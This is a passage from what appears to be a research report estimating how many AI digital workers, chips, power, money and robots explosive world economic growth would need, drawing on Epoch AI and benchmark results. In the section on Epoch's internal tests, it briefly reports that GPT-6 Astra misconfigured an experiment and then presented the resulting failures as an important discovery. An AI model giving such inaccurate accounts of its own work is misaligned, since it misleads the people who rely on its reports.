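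This correction works for the first few million digital workers but is far off for the next hundred million, because engineers' high pay is partly due to their scarcity. If software work made up 2% of all labour by value, 5 to 10 million digital engineers would be enough to fill every software job, and output would be 1.2% higher (own arithmetic: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 × $50 trillion = $1.02 trillion of labour; (1 ÷ 0.98)^0.6 = 1.012). If GPT-5 had been able to do an engineer's whole job, OpenAI's chips might already have been able to run close to that many in 2025. Any additional digital workers would have to do lower-paid work.

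Differences between countries raise a similar problem. An average American worker earns about $67,000, nearly five times the world average (own arithmetic from Erdil and Besiroglu's figures: 0.6 × $20 trillion ÷ 180 million). If every digital worker were worth that much, the world would need about 410 million for a 30% rise in output. But part of an American's higher pay comes from the machines, roads and well-run firms around the job, and a digital accountant working for a small shop in Lagos would not have those. The number of full substitutes needed is probably between 410 million and 2 billion.

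Digital workers could also be faster or better than people. The count already includes speed, since a copy that works ten times as fast counts as ten workers. Such a copy saves chips only if it uses less than ten times as much computing. Better work is harder to count, since a new antibiotic is worth more than another million hours of ordinary laboratory work. Epoch AI notes that AI will also be able to do tasks that no person could, which would raise output in a way that adding workers could not match.

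Making digital workers faster adds little to output if AI is confined to too few tasks. With f at 0.2 and σ at 0.5, making 2.5 billion digital workers ten times as fast has the same effect as adding another 22.5 billion. Either change raises the total gain in output from 24% to only 30%.

A workforce concentrated in research would raise output mainly by improving technology. Productivity would have to rise by 30%. At the returns to research of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use, this would take additional research equal to 1.27 times all research done so far (own arithmetic: 1.3^(1/0.32) = 2.27). If research effort has grown by 4% a year, all past research equals 25 years of work at today's pace, so doing the additional research in one year would take 32 times today's effort. If 10 million people now do research, that means adding about 300 million digital researchers, far fewer than the 2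 billion needed for ordinary work. But nobody has seen research effort rise 32-fold in a year. Even if so many researchers could divide up the work, firms would still have to put their discoveries to use within the year.

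## How fast the compute stock can grow and what it would cost

If chip sales keep growing as they have since 2024, the world will have enough computing for 2 billion digital workers early in 2029. That would take about 310 million H100 equivalents, with 135 million running the workers and the rest training models or running experiments. But the chips bought in 2028 alone would cost more than $4 trillion, over four times the world's current annual investment in AI. The date depends more on how long factories and investors can sustain this growth than on how many chips exist today.

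### The stock in 2026

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Customers need time to install them, so about 16 million were running if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a lower total because it dates from January 2026, when Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October 2025.

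The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents arrived that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they added another 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year (own arithmetic). Google's chips fit this rate, since Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.8 million in the same quarter of 2025.

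Published growth rates differ because they measure different things over different periods.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | Computing power sold per quarter | 2022 to late 2025 |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | Computing power sold per quarter | Since 2024 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | World compute stock | 2025 |
| 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | 8-bit computing capacity | Latest year, published November 2026 |
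| 2.3-fold | 10 months | Nvidia's chips only | From 2019, an older Epoch AI estimate |
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 |

Epoch AI explains that the seven-month doubling time for sales includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Without that surge, the doubling time is nine months, the trend since 2024 that Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total stock has grown faster than sales because it started so small, but its growth should slow towards 2.5-fold a year. On the estimate above, the stock grew 2.7-fold in 2026, close to the measured 2.6-fold. Davidson and colleagues' simulation of a singularity within six years uses the older, faster rate.

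The New York Times mixed up two of these measures in July 2026. In an article quoted by Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, it reported 20 million AI chips "today", doubling every nine months to reach 200 million by the end of 2028. But 20 million was the total for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. Doubling every nine months from that date gives 320 million by the end of 2028, and applying the nine-month doubling time to sales instead gives 345 million (own arithmetic).

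### Gains that overlap

A digital workforce can grow through more chips, more work per chip, or models that are cheaper to run. The first two together produced the 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity that Li measured, with 2.6-fold coming from added chip speed and 1.8-fold from more work per unit of speed. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the price of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

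The number of digital workers could grow 26-fold a year. Multiplying 4.6 by 13 gives 60-fold, which would turn OpenAI's 7 million in October 2025 into 2 billion by early 2027, but this counts better hardware twice because the 13-fold fall in price already includes it. Each year, a dollar buys about 30% more chip speed, by Epoch AI's estimate, and each unit of speed runs 1.8 times as many agents. Better hardware therefore explains a 2.3-fold fall in price, which leaves about 5.6-fold for more efficient models and any change in profit margins (own arithmetic: 13 ÷ (1.3 × 1.77) = 5.6; 2.6 × 1.77 × 5.6 = 26).

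Even that rate applies only to AI that never becomes more capable. A vast number of AI workers at GPT-5's level would soon run out of tasks they could do, and more capable models cost more to run and often reason for longer. So far, users have spent most of the savings on more and harder work. Token use at Google and worldwide has, according to Epoch AI, grown about tenfold a year, almost as fast as the price of fixed performance has fallen. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reports that heavy users of agents consume up to four times as many tokens as before. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens, or $75,000 over 250 working days (own arithmetic).

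The amount of work each chip does may also grow more slowly in future. Much of the recent gain came from faster memory. Epoch AI estimated in May that total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for processing speed. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, growth in work per chip will depend on processing speed.

The central case below therefore counts only additional chips. It assumes that harder tasks and longer reasoning use up all the gains from better chips and cheaper models.

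### Most chips do other work

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's running stock at the end of 2025. Including the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, the share was about 38%, or 6.1 million H100 equivalents (own arithmetic from the medians in Epoch AI's survey of chip users). OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research. If the other four did the same, the five companies had about 3 million H100 equivalents for running their models, or 19% of the stock. The figure of 310 million is based on a much higher share, 44%, which would hold if every chip in the world belonged to a company like OpenAI.

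Other companies use the remaining chips to generate images, run open models, serve cloud customers or choose which posts and advertisements people see. Some of those open models are digital workers too, so 19% is probably too low.

AI developers can also gain computing power quickly by taking over existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. If digital workers could do valuable work, their developers could outbid many of the current users. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples. They would reach 40% of the total in two and a half years and about 80% in five, after which they could grow only as fast as the total.

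### When the chips would be ready

The table gives the date by which enough chips would be running to support 2 billion digital workers, under three assumptions about how fast chip sales, measured in computing power, grow after 2026. In the low case, spending on chips stays at its 2026 level, and sales grow by 30% a year only because each dollar buys more computing. In the central case, sales grow 2.5-fold a year. In the high case, sales growth returns to the 3.3-fold annual rate measured since 2022.

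| Requirement | Total stock needed | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million for the workers, with newer chips | 175 million | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2028 |
| 135 million for the workers | 310 million | Early 2031 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2028 |
| 135 million, but only 20% of the stock available | 675 million | Mid-2033 | Late 2029 | Mid-2029 |
| 2.7 billion, if each worker needs a brain's worth of computing | 6.1 billion | After 2040 | 2032 | 2031 |

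(Own calculations. They start from 53 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, allow three months for installation, and assume that 44% of the stock runs digital workers except in the third row. They leave out worn-out chips, which would delay the low case most.)

Errors in counting today's chips have little effect on the projected dates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about 1.5-fold in either direction, and if the compute stock doubles every nine months, a 1.5-fold error moves the date by only five months. Growth in spending matters more, because holding spending at its 2026 level delays the main case by two years. These dates are for the hardware only, and two billion digital workers would raise output by 30% only if AI could also do about 35% of all tasks by then.

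The central date in the last row is not credible, because continuing the trend until 2031 would cost about $31 trillion that year, more than total world investment today (own arithmetic from the costs below). If a full substitute needs as much computing as a brain is thought to use, today's growth can't supply 2 billion of them unless output has already risen a great deal or chip prices fall much faster.

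### The price of 135 million H100s

Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $43,000 and is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so it costs about $17,000 per H100 equivalent. Servers, cables, cooling and buildings add at least as much again. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. A B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, and a site needs roughly twice as much power as its chips draw.

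| For 135 million H100 equivalents | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips | $2.3 trillion |
| Servers, networks, buildings and power equipment | $2.5 trillion |
| Total capital cost | $4.8 trillion |
| Power capacity | 150 gigawatts |
| Electricity, per year | $105 billion |

(Own calculations: 135 million × $17,000; 135 million × 1,400 watts ÷ 2.53 × 2 = 150 gigawatts; 150 × $32 billion = $4.8 trillion. Electricity assumes constant full power at $80 per megawatt-hour.)

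New Carlisle has only 700,000 H100 equivalents, because its Amazon chips need more power for the same speed. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100 equivalent, the total would be $6.8 trillion, and the chips would need 212 gigawatts of power capacity. Google's newest chips would lower the total cost, because Google pays its supplier about a third as much per unit of speed as Nvidia's customers pay.

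Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of GWP. At that rate, the $4.8 trillion would equal about five years of AI investment. It also equals 18% of the world's total annual investment, if that is a quarter of GWP, and a little under 10% of the world's annual wages. The full stock of 310 million would cost about $11 trillion at the same prices.

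The chips to run one digital worker would cost about $2,400 installed, or $5,500 including a share of the chips for training and experiments. Both figures are below the average human wage of $14,000 a year. If each digital worker instead needed as much computing as a human brain, the installed cost would be $48,000 per worker, and 2 billion workers would cost $95 trillion, about 90% of GWP (own arithmetic).

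The difficulty is spending so much so quickly. At current prices, the 33 million H100 equivalents added in 2026 would cost about $1.2 trillion, close to actual investment. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, the central case would require $2.3 trillion in 2027 and $4.4 trillion in 2028, and the high case would require $7.6 trillion in 2028 (own arithmetic).

### Memory and packaging

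High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest physical limit. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The HBM market almost doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but further growth depends mostly on new factories, which take about two years to build. In July, Chip Briefing quoted a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that capacity would grow by only a quarter in the two years to mid-2029. Samsung expects the wider memory shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*.

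Memory could already be too scarce for the central case. The forecast of HBM shipments that Li and Bye use implies enough memory for about 33 million GB300 chips from 2025 through 2027, or 83 million H100 equivalents. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would require 130 million H100 equivalents over the same period. If memory limited sales to 83 million and growth then returned to 2.5-fold a year, there would be enough chips running for 2 billion workers around the end of 2029, ten months later than in the central case (own arithmetic).

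Manufacturers could make more HBM by converting production lines that now make ordinary memory for phones and computers. In 2025, HBM made up only about 23% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory it belongs to (own arithmetic from TrendForce's DRAM revenue forecast). TrendForce forecasts that DRAM revenue will quadruple to $619 billion in 2026. Most of the increase comes from higher prices, which give manufacturers a strong reason to expand. But memory makers have gone through many booms and busts. Shares of SK Hynix, a leading supplier, fell 52% between June and late July as investors worried that the current boom would also end in a bust.

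Packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, looks easier to expand. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging in 2025. But packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip manufacturing, has grown from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,000 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Chips ship about eight weeks after packaging, so new capacity soon leads to more chips. Packaging's share of component spending has fallen from 19% to 15%, whereas a worsening shortage would probably have raised it.

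### Chip factories

Advanced processors are less scarce. AI's share of them was 12% in 2025, so it could grow about eightfold, but only if phone makers gave up advanced chips altogether. In the central case, sales rise 16-fold between 2025 and 2028, so better designs and new factories would have to supply the remaining doubling (own arithmetic).

A new chip factory takes about two years to build, and finished chips ship about 16 weeks after the processors leave the factory. Companies would therefore need to start building most of the extra capacity for 2028 by the end of 2026. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced processors, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could stop the compute stock from growing. China is trying to build an alternative, and people familiar with its plans told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese chipmakers aim to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers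 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Even if they succeed, most of that output would come too late for the central date.

### Electricity

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. With B300 chips, a stock of 310 million H100 equivalents would need about 340 gigawatts, a tenth of the world's average electricity generation. The United States has received 72% of AI computing since 2022. At that share, its data centres would need about 250 gigawatts, half the country's average generation (own arithmetic, taking average generation as 3,500 gigawatts worldwide and 500 in the United States).

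More efficient chips would reduce the power requirement. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, so its computing power per watt rose by a third each year. If the whole compute stock improved at that rate for two more years, the American requirement would fall to about 140 gigawatts, still more than a quarter of the country's average generation. Power stations and transmission lines usually take years to build, and protests against data centres have spread across the country.

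Companies can afford to pay much more for electricity if they get it sooner. In the estimate above, a year's electricity costs about 2% as much as the hardware, so a data centre could pay three times the normal price for power from its own gas turbines without adding much to its total costs. Some sites have grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 went from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents in under six months. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 in 2027. The world would need many more companies expanding on that scale within two years.

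### Money

The companies that pay for most of the chips are running out of spare cash. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their combined investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing investment after that, they would need to borrow, bring in new shareholders or earn more revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee up to $250 billion of support for OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips, which would leave Nvidia with heavy losses if OpenAI failed.

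Higher prices also reduce how much computing the money buys. Microsoft's planned investment of $190 billion for its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion to cover higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. If the amount of computing a dollar buys stopped rising, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, instead of 1.9-fold, to sustain the central case.

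Investment by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year. If that continued and chip performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, the stock would reach the central target only a few months late. The market research firm IDC expects slower growth, with spending on AI infrastructure rising from $318 billion in 2025 to just over $1 trillion in 2029, or about 33% a year. IDC evidently counts less spending than Epoch AI does, but at its growth rate the stock would still reach the target in late 2029 (own arithmetic).

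Investors might provide such sums if they expected AI to raise world output by 30%. That increase would be worth about $31 trillion a year, several times the cost of the chips. The hypothetical planner in *GATE* would spend far more than anyone has proposed. But developers would collect only part of the gain, and they have to buy the chips before they know how much work AI can do.

AI companies' revenue is growing fast, from a small base. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The $4.4 trillion needed in 2028 is about a hundred times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Epoch AI concludes that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their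 compute every year only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

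## Missing skills, physical work and other limits

Even with enough chips, a 30% increase in world output would require AI that can do about 35% of all human work. Tests on paid work suggest that the best model of November 2026 can do less than half of that 35%. Most of the rest is physical work that requires robots, and factories can't build robots as fast as companies can copy software.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

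The most direct evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed. The agents received the same instructions and files. The work included 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the professional's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

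Scores have risen quickly since. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

More generous test conditions explain part of the rise. The original agents could spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150, work for up to 24 hours, use more than 30 professional programs, and revise its work after criticism from a second AI.

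Even with a pass rate of 41%, AI may be able to take over a smaller share of this work by value. In 2025 the leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of $143,991), because it succeeded at the cheaper ones. Clients also can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. If every attempt cost $150, trying AI first and hiring a person after a failure would save money only on projects worth more than $363, well above the median price (own arithmetic: 150 ÷ 0.413 = 363).

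Someone must also check the results. The evaluators took 11 minutes on average, but they had a professional's version beside them, which a client would not. AI judges don't yet work, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted two to three times as many results from new models as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude block. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

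The pass rate could also be too low as a measure of automation. A rejected project may still contain usable work that saves hours for a freelancer who fixes the rest.

AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. Forecasts that measure difficulty by task length, such as Tadepalli's for AI research, may therefore work for software but not for remote work in general.

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical work, teamwork, and anything that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service. It also leaves out work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

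### The daily work of a research group

Epoch AI got much less favourable results when it tested six models on its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. Graders scored the work by hand, giving Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main finding.

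An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of an employee's requirements that a model meets, so a model that scores 65% has still failed the task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models.

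The result of zero tasks passed understates what AI can do, because a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always show AI failing. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

The gap between 82% of requirements and no finished tasks also suggests that automation could come in jumps. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it would complete the whole task 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that would rise to 60%, and at 99%, to 90% (own arithmetic: 0.82^10, 0.95^10 and 0.99^10). Real requirements aren't independent, but a similar gap appears in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77% on average but passed only 46% of the tasks.

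Both tests cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public AI tests with an official list of 18,797 tasks in American jobs and finds that they cover 924, or about 5%. Coverage is especially low in medicine, where only 12 of 89 occupations have at least one reasonably covered task. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that even a perfect score on computer tasks would not cover most jobs in full, because using a computer is usually only one of many tasks in a job.

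### How much work needs a body

Roughly 84% of the world's jobs require somebody to be there in person, for example to pick fruit, lay pipes or hold a patient steady. The other 16%, or 560 million jobs, could be done from a computer (own estimate: 0.421 × 0.30 + 0.579 × 0.05 = 0.155). This assumes that people could do 5% of informal jobs remotely, which make up 57.9% of the total, and 30% of formal jobs. The 30% is the approximate figure Besiroglu cited for American jobs, and is probably generous for formal jobs worldwide.

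Remote jobs pay better than other jobs, so their share of labour by value is larger than their share of jobs. Their share by value is about 36% if they pay three times as much as other jobs, 27% if they pay twice as much and 48% if they pay five times as much. Physical and in-person work therefore accounts for between half and three quarters of the world's labour by value, with 64% as a central guess.

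If the Remote Labor Index represented all remote work, a 41.3% pass rate would mean AI could do about 15% of the world's labour by value (0.413 × 0.355 = 0.147). The table shows how much output could rise if AI could do that share, and how much if it could do every remote job. It assumes an unlimited number of digital workers, so it doesn't account for the shortage of chips.

| What AI can do | σ | Output gain if nobody changes jobs | Output gain if displaced workers move |
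|---|---|---|---|
| 41% of remote work | 0.3 | 4% | 8% |
| 41% of remote work | 0.5 | 10% | 14% |
| All remote work | 0.3 | 12% | 24% |
| All remote work | 0.5 | 30% | 44% |

(Own calculations, with a labour exponent of 0.6 and other capital fixed. Output is multiplied by (1−f)^(−0.6σ/(1−σ)), with f at 0.147 or 0.355. In the last column, the 6.4% or 15.5% of workers whom AI displaces spread evenly over the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there.)

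Today's best model therefore falls short of a 30% gain in every case. Automating all remote work might produce one year of explosive growth, but only if σ is nearer 0.5 than 0.3 and firms complete the automation within about a year. For explosive growth to continue after that, AI would have to do physical work too.

The last column assumes that people can find work AI can't do. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do their next jobs, whereas an AI with general skills might. The newsletter Import AI (July 2026) bet that AI systems are gaining useful skills faster than people are gaining advantages over them. If so, displaced office workers would do better to move to physical jobs than to other office jobs, though how long the physical jobs lasted would depend on progress in robotics.

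### What a robot body would add

Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether robots would cost more than the computing that controls them. The spot-welding system they price at $100,000 does only one job in one place, and that price is from 2015.

A robot can work more than one shift, so its cost per digital worker is lower than its price. The table adds the cost of robots to the $2,400 of chips that each digital worker needs today, and assumes two thirds of digital workers need a body. It then uses Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model to calculate what share of its output an economy would have to invest to grow by 30% a year.

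| Robot | Average cost of a digital worker | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | 6% |
| $20,000, working three shifts | $6,800 | 12% |
| $100,000, working three shifts | $24,600 | 28% |
| $100,000, working one shift | $69,100 | 58% |

(Own calculations from (cost ÷ $150,000)^0.7, which ignores wear. The $20,000 price is an assumption about mass production, not a quotation.)

If each robot cost $100,000 and worked three shifts, robots would account for 90% of the cost, but an economy could still reach explosive growth by investing about as much as some countries already do. If a full substitute for a worker needed as much computing as a human brain, the chips would cost $48,000 per worker, about twice the average robot cost per worker.

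Building enough robots quickly looks harder than paying for them. If two thirds of 2 billion digital workers needed robot bodies and each robot covered three shifts, the world would need about 440 million robots. At $100,000 each, they would cost $44 trillion, well over a year of the world's total investment. Factories now make perhaps half a million industrial robots a year, most far less versatile than these would have to be.

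| Yearly growth in robot production | Years to build 440 million |
|---|---|
| 30% | 20 |
| Doubling | 9 |
| 2.5-fold, like recent chip sales | 7 |

(Own arithmetic, adding up production from half a million a year and ignoring robots that wear out.)

So even if robot production could grow the way AI chip production has, there would be enough robots only several years after there were enough chips. Robots would also need motors, gears, batteries and hands that last, whereas AI chipmakers could build on an existing semiconductor industry.

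AI might shorten this delay by directing untrained workers. A new robot factory needs electricians, machinists and technicians, who take years to train. An AI watching through an untrained worker's camera might say which cable to connect next and notice if the worker picked the wrong one. Former office workers could then help build the factories. On the estimate above, even 41% of remote workers is 230 million people.

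AI guidance for physical workers could matter before robots became common. If AI did all remote work and its guidance made everyone in physical jobs 25% more productive, the 24% gain in the earlier table would become 42%, even with σ at 0.3 (own arithmetic: 1.24 × 1.25^0.6 = 1.42). But the 25% is only an illustration. Instructions can replace knowledge much more easily than manual skill, so an untrained person following them through an earpiece still can't weld as neatly as a welder.

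### Land, energy and minerals

Even if AI and robots did all the work, inputs that investment can't quickly expand could still limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and physical capital the most likely limits, and estimate how far the use of land and energy could grow.

- **Land.** Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, which they round to 100-fold.
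- **Energy.** They put the sunlight reaching the Earth at 4.4 × 10^16 watts and human energy use at 4 × 10^13 watts, which leaves room for about a 1,000-fold expansion.

If output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, growth of 30% a year could last 16 years under the unrounded land limit and about 27 under the energy limit (own arithmetic: ln 67 ÷ ln 1.3 = 16; ln 1,100 ÷ ln 1.3 = 27). Erdil and Besiroglu say that a 100-fold expansion permits explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. However, a 100-fold expansion over 20 years is only 26% growth a year. To reach 30% a year, it would have to happen within about 17.5 years.

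These limits are generous because reaching them would mean using every field and forest and capturing all sunlight. If people agreed to build on only a tenth of habitable land, there would be room for about seven years of 30% growth. But taller buildings and more efficient machines would allow more output from the same land and energy. Physical limits like these could stop explosive growth if it went on for a long time, but they would not prevent a short period of it.

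Sunlight is plentiful, but how fast we can build panels, wires and storage is a more immediate limit. For physical capital in general, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which grew by about 10% a year for a long time and by 15% in its best year. They argue that an economy with AI to help would only have to double that peak to reach explosive growth. But China was adopting technology that other countries had already developed, and it could import machines and materials from them, whereas the world as a whole has nowhere else to import from.

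Minerals are missing from their list. Mining companies can dig faster in existing mines, but a new mine often takes more than a decade to find, approve and build. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, but how far a 5% input can hold back output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it (σ). If σ is 1, doubling everything else would raise output by 93%. If σ is 0.3, a fixed supply of resources would cap output at 3.6 times its starting level, and an economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about five years (own arithmetic: 2^0.95 = 1.93; 20^(0.3/0.7) = 3.6). High prices would encourage recycling and substitutes, so σ is probably higher over ten years than over one.

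In the 2026 feedback-loop model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, a fixed input that accounts for 10% of production raises the share of tasks AI must automate for growth to become hyperbolic only from 13% to 14%. In the simplified version of their formula, the fixed input lowers the weight on general research from 0.53 to 0.46 and the weight on output from 1 to 0.86, but it doesn't affect the weights of 1 on software and 5 on hardware. The total therefore falls only from 7.53 to 7.31, and the threshold rises from 13.3% to 13.7% (own derivation, with exponents of 0.6 on labour, 0.3 on machines and 0.1 on the fixed input). This result assumes that σ is 1, which rules out the possibility that a shortage of copper or land halts growth.

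Erdil and Besiroglu also make a cruder estimate from history. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one new obstacle emerged when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. If obstacles are equally likely at each stage of acceleration, there is a 40% chance that another will emerge before growth becomes ten times as fast. A single past case is very weak evidence, and they settle on a much lower probability that scarce inputs would prevent explosive growth.

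### Laws that slow AI or reserve work for people

Governments could slow AI development because it is unusually visible. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find, and Erdil and Besiroglu think rules for training runs above about 10^27 FLOP would be enforceable for some time. Courts could restrict the data that companies train on. Governments could also require human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms, which would make that supervision a weak link. Such laws could become popular after a frightening accident.

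Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the potential gains are too large for restrictions to last. A country that held back would fear falling behind its rivals economically and militarily. They expect restrictions to work like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and machines from being exported to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers got both out, and the government eventually gave up. A limit on training would also weaken with time. If better software halved the computing needed for a given ability every 9 to 16 months, as they cite for computer vision, the computing needed would fall by a factor of between 13 and 100 in five years (own arithmetic).

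This reply works better against bans on developing AI than against rules about its use. A country doesn't need a treaty to decide who may perform surgery or sign prescriptions, and a hospital can't get permission from abroad to ignore those rules. Such rules can last a long time because they protect the people who hold the jobs. If countries that produce half of world output kept growth to 3%, the others would have to grow by 57% for GWP to rise by 30% (own arithmetic). Strict rules in a few large economies could therefore prevent explosive growth in GWP, though preventing it in every country would be harder.

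Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Regulation seems much more likely to delay it by some years than to block it permanently, but a delay could spread a one-time surge over so many years that annual growth never reaches 30%.

### Firms that change slowly

Technology also spreads slowly even when no law restricts it. Firms have to reorganise their work, connect AI to old records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade managers to give up their staff. Even the 44% gain in the most favourable case above would add less than 4% a year if adoption took ten years. Firms would have to complete adoption in about 17 months to produce 30% annual growth (own arithmetic: ln 1.44 ÷ ln 1.3 = 1.39 years).

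Unreliable AI would give firms a good reason to wait before adopting it. If one person could supervise ten digital workers, 2 billion digital workers would need 200 million supervisors. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention that firms might deliberately keep AI less independent than people, which would leave human decisions as a bottleneck.

Freelance markets are a useful test because clients can switch from people to AI on their next project. In a study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, a small drop for more than three years. But the data end in March 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 5%, so clients may have held back because AI couldn't yet do the work.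 Demand can also move elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

Optimists can reply that adoption doesn't depend on old firms changing, because a new company could use AI workers from its first day and take customers from slower competitors. This is plausible for software or accounting, where a new firm needs little more than computers. It would take much longer to replace a railway, a hospital or the family farms that feed much of the world.

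Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth would speed up near the end of automation even if AI took over tasks at a constant rate, because the last tasks people do hold everything else back and are therefore the most valuable to automate. That is correct in their model, but the end can be a long way off. If AI took over 1% of today's tasks each year, with σ at 0.3 and everyone able to move to the remaining tasks, growth would reach 30% a year only when about 5% of tasks were left, after 95 years (own arithmetic: 0.01 ÷ 0.7 ÷ ln 1.3 = 0.054). They think full automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, mainly because their sources don't find a very large gap between the computing needed for the first useful AI and for AI that can do everything. Those sources measure what AI needs to learn a task, but leave out the time a business needs to hand it over.

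### Customers who want a person

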